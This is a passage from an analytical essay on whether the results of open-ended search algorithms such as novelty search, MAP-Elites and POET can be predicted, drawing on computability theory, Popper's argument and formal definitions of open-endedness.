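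In a population of simulated creatures, an algorithm might record body size as the feature and measure performance by speed. A small creature that moves slowly, but faster than others of its size, gets a high score for local competition even if large creatures with longer legs outrun it. If creatures were compared with the whole population instead, the fastest kind of body might soon drive out the rest.

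As in novelty search, the designer chooses the features and the measure of distance, but she also adds a measure of performance. Which candidates compete with each other is determined during the run, because a candidate's neighbours depend on what else the program has found. With MAP-Elites, a designer could list the categories of result in advance, whereas here she can only describe the space in which the results will lie.

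### POET

In all of these algorithms, the environment stays the same. Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2019) introduced Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), an algorithm that generates new environments while it trains agents to solve them. In their experiment, the environments were two-dimensional obstacle courses and the agents were neural networks that controlled a two-legged walker.

POET starts with a flat course and a random network. It keeps a list of pairs, each consisting of a course and the agent assigned to it, and does three things over and over:

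- It creates new courses by making small random changes to courses whose agents already perform well. It rejects a new course that is too easy or too hard for the current agents, and gives priority to courses that differ from earlier ones.
- It trains each agent on its own course.
- It tests whether an agent from one course does better on another than the agent already there. If so, a copy takes over.

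The program uses scores to limit difficulty. Walkers earn points for moving forward and lose 100 if they fall. A walker must score at least 200 before its course can have offspring, and a new course enters the list only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. The program counts a course as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230. When the list is full, the oldest courses drop out.

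POET trains its agents with evolution strategies, a method that tries many slightly altered copies of a network and shifts the network's weights towards the copies that score best. It therefore trains each agent on an ordinary objective for that agent's own course, but it has no final course that the whole process is supposed to reach.

Wang and colleagues describe a transfer that helped. On the flat course, one agent learned to move forward on its knees. At iteration 400 the program created a similar course with small stumps, where a copy of the agent stumbled at first but eventually learned to stand up and jump over them. At iteration 1,175 a copy of this standing walker replaced the kneeling one on the flat course. After further training it scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training. The better way to cross flat ground came from a course with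 obstacles, which supports Stanley and Lehman's claim that the steps to a result often don't resemble it.

### Whether POET's courses can be solved directly

Wang and colleagues tested whether this roundabout process was necessary. They took five difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents on each from a random start. They ran this training five times per course, for up to 16,000 steps each time. The best scores on the five courses ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed for success. Many of these agents walked up to the first dangerous obstacle and stood still, because falling lowered their score more than stopping did. The training method, evolution strategies, had earlier performed competently on a standard course with similar but easier obstacles, so it can work on this kind of task.

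For a fairer comparison, the researchers built a direct curriculum, a sequence of practice courses leading gradually from flat ground to a chosen difficult target. At each stage, every obstacle setting had an equal chance of staying the same or moving one step closer to its value in the target. The agent advanced when it scored 200, the same score POET required before it generated new courses from an existing one.

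The targets came from three runs of POET, each taking about ten days on 256 processor cores. Wang and colleagues classified courses by how many of three features they had: high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. Courses with one feature were "challenging", those with two were "very challenging", and those with all three were "extremely challenging". They picked six targets from each run, two at every level, and gave the direct curriculum five attempts at each. It often solved the challenging courses but failed at the two higher levels.

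Each attempt had as many training steps as POET had spent on the sequence of courses and transfers that led to the target. However, POET was also training agents on up to 19 other courses, and a better-designed curriculum or objective might have done better. Every target was also a course POET had already solved, so in a sense POET's own results determined the test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of after-the-fact comparison is hard to avoid when an algorithm has no preset target. They also say that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular target chosen in advance.

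In ordinary runs, POET looked for transfers by regularly testing the agents from all the other current courses on a given course. It did this about 19,000 times per run across all courses, and roughly half of these trials found a better agent than the one already there. The team ran POET three more times without transfers, and it produced no extremely challenging courses.

Wang and colleagues say that "there is no way to predict where and when stepping stones emerge", and that this is why POET has to keep trying transfers. Their experiments show that the transfers were valuable, but they don't test whether the successful ones could have been predicted, because nobody tried to forecast them. A predictor with access to the agents' gaits and the shapes of the courses might have done quite well, or no better than chance.

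Before a run of POET, the designer fixes the walker's body, the scoring rules, the five adjustable features of a course (stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and roughness) and the maximum value of each feature. These maximums limit how hard the courses can get, so she knows, for instance, that no gap will be wider than ten units. The run determines which courses appear, which agents learn to cross them, and where the useful skills come from. All three ordinary runs produced solved courses at every level of difficulty, so she might expect a fourth to do the same, although three runs is a small sample.

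### A comparison with modular robots

MAP-Elites is thought to work well because it preserves a variety of stepping stones, but a good final result doesn't confirm this explanation. In *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*, Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2020) examined the ancestors of the best robots as well as the robots themselves. The simulated robots had up to 20 modules, some fixed and some with a movable joint. Both the body and its movements could evolve, which is difficult because adding a module can ruin a way of moving that worked before.

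The researchers compared three algorithms. The first selected only for the distance a robot travelled. The second treated distance and having an unusual body as separate objectives. The third was MAP-Elites, with a grid arranged by the numbers of fixed and movable modules. The researchers tuned each algorithm's mutation settings separately, then gave it 30 runs of 100,000 evaluations.

On flat ground, MAP-Elites found significantly faster robots than either of the other algorithms and was the only one that consistently filled every cell of the grid. It again did best when the researchers moved the final populations to two harder terrains and let them evolve for another 50,000 evaluations. One terrain had a wall to cross, and the other had rings of walls that grew taller towards the outside.

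But when the other two algorithms started on the new terrains with the population that MAP-Elites had evolved, the differences between the three disappeared. This suggests that the variety of bodies mattered more at that point than the method of selection. An algorithm that selects only for distance can do well on a new terrain if it starts with a suitable body, but it may not have kept one. Nordmoen and colleagues say it is hard to predict whether a given algorithm will find a solution in a new environment, though they expect algorithms that maintain diversity to be more likely to cope.

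To study the stepping stones, they traced the ancestry of every robot in the final populations. Robots from MAP-Elites had ancestors with a much wider range of bodies. The algorithm that rewarded unusual bodies also had a fairly diverse population, but each robot's ancestors tended to be alike. So it kept different kinds of robot without making much use of one kind to improve another.

A simple statistical model based on the ancestors' variety and performance accounted for about 91% of the variation in the best distance. But the model would probably have fitted fairly well even if variety had no effect, because its performance measure summed the distances the ancestors had travelled, and good robots usually have good parents. The experiment with the transferred population is more convincing because it changed the starting variety directly.

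The advantage of MAP-Elites also depended on how it chose parents. Nordmoen and colleagues had the program favour stored robots with high "curiosity" scores instead of picking parents uniformly. A robot's score rose by 1 whenever one of its offspring earned a place in the grid and fell by 0.5 whenever one failed. In their previous study, which didn't use this rule, they had found no quantifiable difference in performance between the algorithms, so a forecast based on that study would have missed the advantage.

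## The computability case that outputs are unpredictable in principle

A forecast about MAP-Elites or POET may fail because nobody has run enough trials or understood the algorithm well enough. Computability theory, which studies what algorithms can and can't compute, suggests a deeper reason why some forecasts fail. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018) argue that a system which keeps producing adapted results of growing complexity must be unpredictable even to somebody who knows its rules and starting point completely. If they are right, a faster computer or a better theory wouldn't make such a system predictable.

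### The halting problem and description complexity

The argument starts from a theorem that Alan Turing published in the 1930s. Some programs eventually stop and others run for ever. Running a program for long enough will show that it stops, if it does, but a program that is still running after a year may stop tomorrow or never. Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop. If such an algorithm existed, somebody could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and does the opposite of the answer, running for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever", so either answer would be wrong. Mathematicians call a family of yes-or-no questions undecidable when no algorithm answers all of them correctly.

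The argument also uses description complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of symbols:

*K*(*s*) = min{|*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *s*}

Here *U* is a fixed general-purpose computer, *p* is a program for it and |*p*| is the program's length in bits. Switching to another general-purpose computer changes *K* by at most a constant. A string of a million zeros has low description complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Some very large numbers also have short descriptions, such as "10 to the power of a trillion", but most numbers of that size don't.

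There is also a conditional version. *K*(*E*|*M*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *E* when it receives *M* as input.

### Adaptation, convergence and open-ended evolution

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues model an organism or population as a deterministic system with computable rules *S*, an initial state *M*₀ and a state *M*ₜ at each later time *t*. The environment *E* is a string as well. They call a state adapted if

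*K*(*E*|*M*ₜ) ≤ ε

so a program of at most ε bits can work out the environment from the state. In their example, an organism has to find food at certain coordinates on a grid. It is adapted if a short set of rules can turn its genetic information into the right coordinates. The organism doesn't need to contain a map, as long as somebody could explain its success with a short enough program.

Adaptation is easy to reach by this definition. A program that prints every possible string in order will eventually print *E* and then move on to the next string. A stronger condition, convergence, excludes such a program by requiring the system to become adapted at some time δ and stay adapted from then on. If the environment keeps changing, the condition used is weak convergence, which requires the system to be adapted at infinitely many times but allows gaps between them.

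They say a system shows open-ended evolution if, for every time, there is a later time at which its state is more complex. This too is easy to satisfy. If description complexity is the measure, the program that prints every string qualifies, because its strings get longer and some of them are random. Strong open-ended evolution also limits how far complexity can fall below an earlier level. This limit can grow, but only more slowly than the complexity does.

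### Why a predictable adaptation time has a short description

Suppose an algorithm *D* can check, for any time, whether the system has converged by then. Anybody could then describe the time of first convergence as "the first time that *D* approves". To turn this description into a number, a computer needs only *D*, the system's rules, the environment and the initial state. Therefore

*K*(δ) ≤ *K*(*D*) + *K*(*S*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*M*₀) + a constant

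If those four items take 10,000 bits altogether, the description complexity of δ can't be much more than 10,000 bits. δ may still be enormous, because enormous numbers can have short descriptions. Conversely, if δ is much more complex than the system, environment and initial state together, then no algorithm of reasonable length can find it. (The restriction to reasonable length is necessary because a programmer could otherwise cheat by writing δ into the algorithm.)

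### The halting construction

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues show that undecidable cases exist by building a system around the halting problem. They choose an environment *E* and another string *s* such that no program of ε bits or fewer can turn *s* into *E*. Then they take any program *T*. At each time *t*, the system runs *T* for *t* steps and outputs *E* if *T* has stopped or *s* if it hasn't.

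The system therefore adapts if and only if *T* stops, and at the same step. An algorithm that could tell, for every system of this kind, whether it will ever adapt would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. There is also no general formula for a deadline by which such a system must adapt if it ever will, because anyone could then run *T* until the deadline and conclude that it would never stop if it hadn't by then. An observer who knows everything about the system can easily compute each step, but may wait forever without learning whether it will adapt.

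Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also conclude that the adaptation times of some such systems are far more complex than the systems themselves. That doesn't seem to follow, because in this construction the adaptation time is the number of steps *T* takes to stop, and "run *T* and count the steps" is a short description of that number. They make the same observation about halting times earlier in the paper. So the adaptation time may be longer than any formula allows, but it can't be complex in their sense. The undecidability comes from asking for one algorithm that handles every *T*.

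### The theorem about strong open-ended evolution

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues' main theorem concerns systems that repeatedly adapt to a changing environment. If the adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can list the times at which they occur, and any algorithm can identify only a finite number of them. They conclude that strong open-ended evolution requires undecidability, and that how the system adapts at each stage is also unpredictable.

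They prove this for three measures of complexity, all of which give low values to random strings as well as to very regular ones:

- Sophistication splits a nearly shortest description of a string into a program that captures its structure and leftover data that have none, and counts only the program. The result depends on how much longer than the shortest description the split may be, and the theorem holds for some setting of that tolerance.
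- Coarse sophistication builds the tolerance into the measure as a penalty, because small changes in it can otherwise have a large effect.
- Busy beaver logical depth measures how long a short description takes to run, on a scale set by the slowest programs of each length that eventually stop.

The proof for sophistication assumes, for contradiction, that an algorithm could list the adaptation times. That algorithm, the system's fixed rules and the number *i* would then be enough to describe the *i*-th adapted state. Infinitely many values of *i* are close to random and count as data without structure, so the sophistication of the corresponding states would hardly grow. Apart from constants, its upper limit would rise with the logarithm of the logarithm of *i*, which is only about 5 when *i* is a billion. Complexity would therefore keep falling back to a low level, which strong open-ended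 evolution doesn't allow.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds for every adequate measure that gives random objects low complexity. They admit that a known procedure for generating strings with great logical depth, a related measure proposed by Charles Bennett, challenges the conjecture.

### Whether any system meets the conditions

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give one example of a system that shows strong open-ended evolution, adapted from a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Its organisms are programs. The adapted version checks every program within a certain number of mutations of the current one and picks the program that runs longest before stopping. The record running times grow faster than any computable function. But finding the longest-running program that stops requires a solution to the halting problem, so no computer can run this system.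 The researchers acknowledge this and suggest thinking of the biosphere as a huge parallel computer that keeps approximating solutions to the problem of survival, but this analogy doesn't supply a computable example.

It appears that no computable system in a computable environment can have strong open-ended evolution among its adapted states. The framework assumes that both the system and its environment are computable. For any time *t*, an algorithm can therefore compute the state and the environment, then run the finitely many programs of up to ε bits on the state in parallel. If one of them outputs the environment, *t* is an adaptation time. If none has done so yet, the algorithm can't always rule *t* out, because some programs may never stop. By working on all the times in rotation, the algorithm would produce an endless list of adaptation times, though not in chronological order. But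 the theorem implies that no algorithm can produce such a list for a system with strong open-ended evolution.

If this is right, the theorem is true of computable systems only because none of them meets its conditions. It would then limit the complexity that a computable search can sustain, but wouldn't show whether a search that somebody could run is predictable. This doesn't affect the halting construction, because that construction doesn't depend on open-ended evolution.

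### Predicting where evolution will never go

In *Computability, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and an inherent limit on the predictability of evolution*, Day (2011) proves a different theorem that doesn't need a measure of complexity. He asks whether an evolving population will ever reach a particular state, such as another pandemic with the 1918 strain of influenza. To separate this question from practical difficulties, he assumes a perfect model that gives the population's next state from its current one.

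Somebody with this model can follow evolution for as many steps as she likes, and she'll see the 1918 strain if it comes back. But if it hasn't come back after a million steps, she still doesn't know that it never will. Day shows that an algorithm can settle every question of this type if and only if evolution is progressive. By this he means that there is a computable way to assign each possible state a different whole number so that the number always rises as the population evolves.

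If evolution is progressive, meaning that the population's state number always rises, we can find out whether it will ever reach state 500 by running the model until the number is above 500. If the population hasn't visited the state by then, it never will. Conversely, if an algorithm can already tell which states evolution will reach, we can number the states so that the population's number always rises. The unreachable states get odd numbers, and the reachable ones get even numbers in the order in which they occur. This numbering may have no biological meaning, and Day says that some readers may prefer to treat the theorem as a definition of progressive evolution.

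Day's theorem concerns whether a single system will ever reach any given state. If evolution isn't progressive, no algorithm can answer this question for every state, even with a perfect model. Day says the difficulty lies in predicting which states evolution will *never* reach, which also matters to anyone who wants a guarantee that a search will never produce something harmful.

He notes that the theorem still allows short-term predictions and correct answers to many particular questions about the distant future. It covers only predictions deduced from a model, so it doesn't rule out inference from past cases. Biologists expect bacteria and viruses to evolve drug resistance partly because they have seen it happen repeatedly. Similarly, someone who has seen thirty-nine of forty maze runs succeed can expect the next one to succeed.

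### Rice's theorem, irreducibility and weak emergence

Three other ideas often come up in this discussion, and they differ in how much they exclude.

Rice's theorem extends the halting problem to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on what a program computes and not on how it is written. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it has such a property. The proof resembles the construction with *s* and *E*. Given any program *T*, we can write a second program that runs *T* and, if *T* stops, then behaves like a program that has the property. This assumes that a program that runs forever without producing a result lacks the property. If such a program has it, the proof uses the opposite property instead. An algorithm that could always tell whether the second program has the property could also tell whether *T* stops, and would therefore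 solve the halting problem.

The theorem doesn't cover what a program does within a fixed number of steps, and it allows correct answers about many individual programs. Lehman and Stanley's summary, that in general nobody can know an algorithm's outcome without running it, is therefore slightly inaccurate. The theorem doesn't address whether there is a quicker way to find a program's outcome than running it, and running a program that never stops won't show that it never stops.

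In *A New Kind of Science*, Stephen Wolfram describes a system as computationally irreducible if predicting its behaviour takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself." There is then little or no shortcut, but anyone who carries out the computation can still get the answer. Wolfram contrasts simple repetitive grid patterns, whose distant future is easy to deduce, with a more complicated pattern whose behaviour he says only "appears to be" irreducible. It is often very hard to prove that nobody will ever find a shortcut.

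Bedau calls a state weakly emergent if one can derive it only by simulation, and his account has the same weakness. He concedes that he knows of no proof that his examples, including the growth of the R pentomino, require simulation. He thinks the evidence is strong enough without a proof, since nobody has found another way to derive them.

A weakly emergent state is also different from an undecidable question, because in Bedau's standard cases a finite simulation reveals it. The Game of Life has examples of both. A simulation shows the R pentomino settling down. But players can build logic gates from patterns that fire gliders and patterns that destroy them, and combine the gates into a general-purpose computer. A method for predicting whether any given pattern will stabilise would therefore solve the halting problem.

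Gershenson (2022), in *Emergence in artificial life*, draws a similar distinction. He holds that weak emergence requires only irreducibility. He himself defines emergence more broadly, as information that is present at one scale and absent at another, which requires neither irreducibility nor undecidability. So a designer whose simulated creatures do something their rules didn't obviously imply hasn't found evidence of undecidability.

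### What the theorems imply for a real computer

Undecidability proofs assume that a system can go through infinitely many states, but a real computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ. If it is deterministic and receives no outside input, then within 2ⁿ steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats forever. Someone with a larger computer could therefore answer any question about its future by running a copy until it halts or repeats a state.

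Such questions are decidable in principle, but checking every possibility would take an impractical amount of computation. A computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Day makes the same point with influenza. The smallest of the virus's eight genome segments has about 800 units of genetic code, which allows 4⁸⁰⁰ different sequences, far more than there are atoms in the universe. He treats such a space as effectively infinite and reports a version of his theorem for that case. It's reasonable to say that nobody will ever settle such questions by checking everything, but the obstacle is then the amount of computation, which a better theory of the particular system might reduce.

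If the designer sets a time limit, as Lehman and Stanley did for the maze, running a copy may take only modest work. The theorems apply to questions such as whether a search would *ever* find a particular robot, given unlimited time and memory. But Stanley and Lehman's readers usually want to know what the next year of research or the next week of computing will produce.

The halting construction shows that no algorithm works for every *T*, but the question may be trivial for a particular *T*, such as one whose first instruction is to stop. To apply the result to novelty search on a given task, somebody would have to show that the task can simulate arbitrary programs, as the Game of Life can. A walled maze in which every robot drives for 400 time steps plainly can't do this.

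Later work sometimes uses the theorems more freely. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) cites the result of Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, with its condition of infinitely many states, as a reason to look for undecidability-related mechanisms that might promote open-endedness. The researchers simulated networks of 100 nodes, each normally either on or off, for a million steps and measured how much the networks kept moving between different long-lasting cycles. Random switching between sets of rules scored highest in evenly built networks with few connections. In unevenly connected networks with irregular timing, its score fell almost to zero.

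These experiments may show something about what keeps a network changing, but they can't test the theorem. A network of 100 on-off nodes has a finite number of states (2¹⁰⁰). Random switching makes a network harder to predict by adding chance, whereas the theorem of Hernández-Orozco and colleagues concerns deterministic systems. López-Díaz and colleagues call their mechanisms "undecidability-adjacent" and present their score as a measure of one aspect of open-endedness over a limited time.

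### Whether dropping the objective matters

None of these theorems depends on how a search selects its candidates. The halting construction involves no selection, and Day's theorem applies to any step-by-step process on the whole numbers. The single example of strong open-ended evolution has an objective, since Chaitin's organisms compete to run as long as possible before stopping.

A search with a clear goal can be as hard to predict as one without. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers above 2, looking for one that isn't the sum of two primes. Its objective is definite and success is immediately recognisable, but nobody knows whether it will ever succeed. Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, has been an open problem since 1742. Conversely, a program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on has no goal and never repeats itself, yet it is completely predictable, since we know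 without running it that its billionth output is a billion.

By Day's criterion, an objective would make prediction easier if its score were a whole number that rose at every step. One could then find out whether the search would ever reach a given state by running it until the score passed that state's score. Real objectives don't work like this, because the best score may stay the same for thousands of evaluations while the population keeps changing. Day makes a similar point about "free fitness", a quantity that never falls in certain models of evolution. Many different populations have the same free fitness, so a great deal of evolution can happen while it stays constant.

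Novelty search with an unlimited archive comes closer to meeting the criterion, because its archive never shrinks and keeps gaining entries. An observer can find out whether one exact archive will ever occur by running the search until its archive is larger than the one in question. The observer still can't tell in general whether a particular robot will ever appear, because it could appear in any of infinitely many archives. The same difficulty arises when the search selects for an objective and can run forever.

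## Arguments from the growth of knowledge and from the observer's point of view

The undecidability results concern programs that can run forever, but other arguments against predicting discoveries would apply even to a search that stops after a day.

### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known of these arguments in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was arguing against the view, which he attributed to Marxists among others, that scientific laws allow us to predict history. According to *Historical Laws*, a review of the book, Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict this growth by rational or scientific methods, so nobody can predict history either. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason for thinking the growth of knowledge unpredictable: "we cannot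 anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." For example, an engineer who predicted the internet in 1957 and explained clearly how it would work would already have made much of the discovery.

Likewise, a designer who wrote down the winning maze network before the run would already have what she was searching for. But this doesn't show that she can't write it down. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's key premise is true only because he defines future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later and don't have now. It compares him to a professor who tells his students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The students may still know every answer. The article accepts, based on past experience rather than logic, that the future will probably bring much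 knowledge that nobody anticipated.

Popper's argument also rules out only predictions that describe a discovery in full. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. Nor does the argument rule out predicting that a discovery will be made by a certain time. For example, another run of novelty search on the hard maze will probably succeed within 250,000 evaluations.

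Forecasts like these can still go wrong. As McDonough explains it, Popper's idea is that an unforeseen advance in knowledge might thwart any prediction about human development. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts about the distant future, but *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* points out that people successfully predict each other's behaviour all the time, for instance from supply and demand, even though knowledge keeps growing. The worry is also much weaker for a program that receives no outside input, because nothing people discover during a maze run will change what the robots do.

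### Whether anyone can list the possibilities

Forecasters often list the possible outcomes and estimate how likely each one is. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that nobody can write such a list for the evolution of life.

Longo and colleagues contrast biology with physics. To predict a planet's path, a physicist first chooses the quantities that matter, such as position and momentum. The possible values of these quantities make up a "phase space", and the laws of motion determine a path through it. Even if chaos makes the path impossible to predict far ahead, the physicist knows the space from the start. In biology, the quantities that matter include functions such as hearing, and evolution keeps creating new ones. Longo and colleagues conclude that nobody can write equations of motion for evolution, because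 nobody can say beforehand which quantities the equations should describe.

One of their examples is the swim bladder, an organ that keeps a fish from sinking or rising. On their account, it evolved from the lungs of lungfish after water got into some of them. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. The swim bladder would make the worm's evolution possible without causing it, a relation they call enablement. They say we couldn't name every change of use like the lung's that might occur in humans over the next three million years, because we can't name all the environments that might matter and wouldn't know when the list was complete. In their words, the possible uses of a part are "indefinite and unorderable", so no algorithm can list them and no law entails which ones will arise.

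Devereaux and Koppl (2024), in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems*, make a similar argument about economies. Economists usually model a decision-maker as having a complete list of possible states of the world. Devereaux and Koppl argue that nobody inside an innovating economy has such a list, and that without one, random or aesthetic searches can produce as much knowledge as logical ones. This is close to Stanley and Lehman's advice to follow what is interesting.

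The swim bladder example is not enough to show that no algorithm can list the uses. A program can print every possible text in order of length, so it would eventually print a description of any use that somebody could put in writing. Almost all of the output would be nonsense, and Longo and colleagues could reply that no program can pick out the real uses beforehand. But that is a different claim, and our failure to name the uses ourselves doesn't prove it.

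The argument is weaker still for a computer search, because the designer defines the space of candidates before the run. A program could list all the maze networks, starting with the smallest, since a computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits. The code and the random seed also determine everything the robots do. But the program doesn't determine what people later do with a result, such as turning an evolved picture into a book cover. So the argument applies better to the uses of a search's results than to the results themselves.

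However, listing every possibility isn't enough to predict which ones will occur. There are 20²⁰⁰ possible proteins of 200 amino acids, or about 10²⁶⁰, and Longo and colleagues note that the universe couldn't make them all even in 10³⁹ times its lifetime. It's easy to write a rule that lists them, but nobody could tell from the list which ones will evolve.

### Laws for the rate of novelty

Kauffman's "adjacent possible" is the set of things one step away from what already exists. Each new thing brings others within reach, as the swim bladder did for the worm. In *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013), Tria, Loreto and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model that predicts how often new things appear but not what they are.

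The model is an urn of coloured balls. At each step, somebody draws a ball at random, records its colour and puts it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour. If that colour has never been drawn before, she also adds ν + 1 balls, each of a different new colour. Suppose ρ is 2, ν is 1, and the urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. If she draws red, she puts it back with two more red balls and adds, say, a green and a yellow one. The urn now holds six balls, three of them red. If she draws red again, she adds two more red balls but no new colours.

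Tria and colleagues show that if ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours drawn after *N* draws, *D*(*N*), eventually grows as

*D*(*N*) ~ *N*^(ν/ρ)

In the example, the exponent is 1/2, so four times as many draws give about twice as many colours. If ν is larger than ρ, the number of colours grows in proportion to the number of draws.

Tria and colleagues compared the model with records of Wikipedia edits, tags on websites, words in texts and songs that people played online. In all four, the number of different items grew more slowly than the total number of items, roughly as a power of it. Related items also came in clusters. Songs by the same writer, for example, were closer together than in a randomly shuffled copy of the record. The simple urn doesn't reproduce this clustering, so they added a preference for drawing balls related to the previous one. They acknowledge that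 their evidence for the adjacent possible is indirect, because the records contain only what people did, not what else they could have done next.

How fast novelties appear depends on whether one leads to others. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) discusses an older urn model in which new colours appear but don't trigger more of them. The number of colours in that model grows only logarithmically, much more slowly than a power law. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (2018) considers a rival explanation, in which all the possibilities are available from the start. A fixed, finite stock must eventually run out, but it might be hard to distinguish from a growing one in a short record.

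Most of the novelties in these records are modest. A song counts as new if the listener hasn't played it before, even if millions of others have. Devereaux and Koppl distinguish unexpected variations on known possibilities from possibilities that nobody could have stated, and they place later work by Loreto in the first group. That seems fair as a description of the data. But the urn model only counts new items, so researchers could test it just as well on patents or on the designs in a search's archive. If it held there, a forecaster could estimate how many new designs the next month would bring without being able to describe any of them. The estimate would fail if discoveries began to open up more or fewer possibilities than before.

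### Open-endedness for a particular observer

Whether something is predictable may also depend on who is predicting it. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make this part of their definition of an open-ended system. The system produces a sequence of results, which they call artifacts, and an observer tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the observer's error in predicting result *T* after seeing the first *t* results, and E is the average over any randomness. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

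- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

An observer who stops watching will always find some later result harder to predict, while one who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given result.

A simple example is a counter that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, depending on a coin toss. The observer's best guess for any future position is the current one, and the average squared error of that guess equals the number of steps between the two positions.

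| Steps seen so far | Error for step 20 | Error for step 30 | Error for step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 15 | 5 | 15 | 25 |

The errors rise from left to right, as novelty requires, and fall from top to bottom, as learnability requires. The same pattern holds for all other steps, so the counter is open-ended by this definition, though few people would expect it to produce anything interesting.

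Hughes and colleagues want to exclude noise. Once an observer has learned the statistics of a television screen full of random dots, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If the television keeps switching to unrelated channels, the observer may keep finding something new, but the old channels don't help her predict the next one. The counter meets both conditions because its current position helps her predict later ones. If she tries to predict the coin tosses instead, her error never changes and the counter meets neither condition. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose what to predict, and her measure of error represents what she finds interesting.

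*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023) gives an earlier definition, under which a process is open-ended if it never stops producing things that the observer considers new. These things don't have to be unpredictable, so a program that just counts upwards can qualify.

### Stronger and weaker observers

If a computer generates the coin tosses, an observer with the code and starting number can predict every position exactly. The counter isn't open-ended for her, although nothing about it has changed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly argues that the same object can look random or structured depending on the observer's computing resources.

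Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself. Strong human players may find its successive strategies surprising and instructive. But an oracle who already knew the optimal strategy and tried to predict AlphaZero's win rate against it would find nothing new. For an average player, AlphaZero's play at some point becomes too strange to learn from. So a system can stop being open-ended for an observer who knows too much or understands too little.

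Hughes and colleagues suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions approached Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry out this method exactly. An observer using it would eventually predict the next output of any deterministic program almost perfectly, so these observers might agree that much of what surprises people isn't very surprising.

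### Unpredictable by definition

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition and concludes that open-ended AI systems are "intrinsically unpredictable". In one sense this follows from the definition, since a system doesn't count as open-ended unless its later results are harder to predict. But to learn whether a particular search is open-ended, and for whom, someone would have to measure how well actual observers predict its results.

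Even then, a system that keeps getting harder to predict may never become hard to predict. The novelty condition requires prediction errors to keep rising, but they could rise from 0.5 to 0.67 to 0.75 and so on without ever reaching 1. If these errors are in millimetres and the designer only needs to know which room a robot will be in, she can predict that as far ahead as she likes.

Sheth and colleagues also argue that a fixed reward makes a system easier to predict, because outcomes with high rewards are more likely than others. That is plausible, but a system with an objective can still be open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition. Their first example is AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which trained to win at Go.

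Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can keep producing novel and learnable results without getting better at anything. They instead consider the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to reach each level of reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep reaching levels that require more information, with the amount growing in proportion to time. An environment with only eight possible actions can't qualify, because choosing among eight actions never takes more than three bits.

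One environment that does qualify resembles an endless row of switches. Each switch the agent turns on adds a fixed but unknown amount to its reward, and these amounts follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Most switches therefore lower the reward, but there are always more that raise it. Before the agent tries any, a forecaster can calculate that about 16% are worth turning on, but not which ones.

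## The case that well-chosen objectives do as well

Designers would have less reason to accept unpredictable results if a search with an objective could produce equally good ones. Critics of novelty search think it often can. Some argue that novelty search succeeds because the designer has already used the behaviour space to specify which differences matter. Others have built searches with many objectives that beat a quality-diversity algorithm on deceptive problems. This criticism mostly concerns how reliably a search reaches good results. It is less relevant to whether anyone can foresee those results, because a search may reach a known goal by steps that nobody expected.

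### Knowledge in the behaviour space

A simple version of the criticism is that novelty is itself an objective. In one sense it is, since the program selects for a score that somebody designed, though defenders reply that the score sets no target point. Either way, the designer has to know something about the task to define novelty well.

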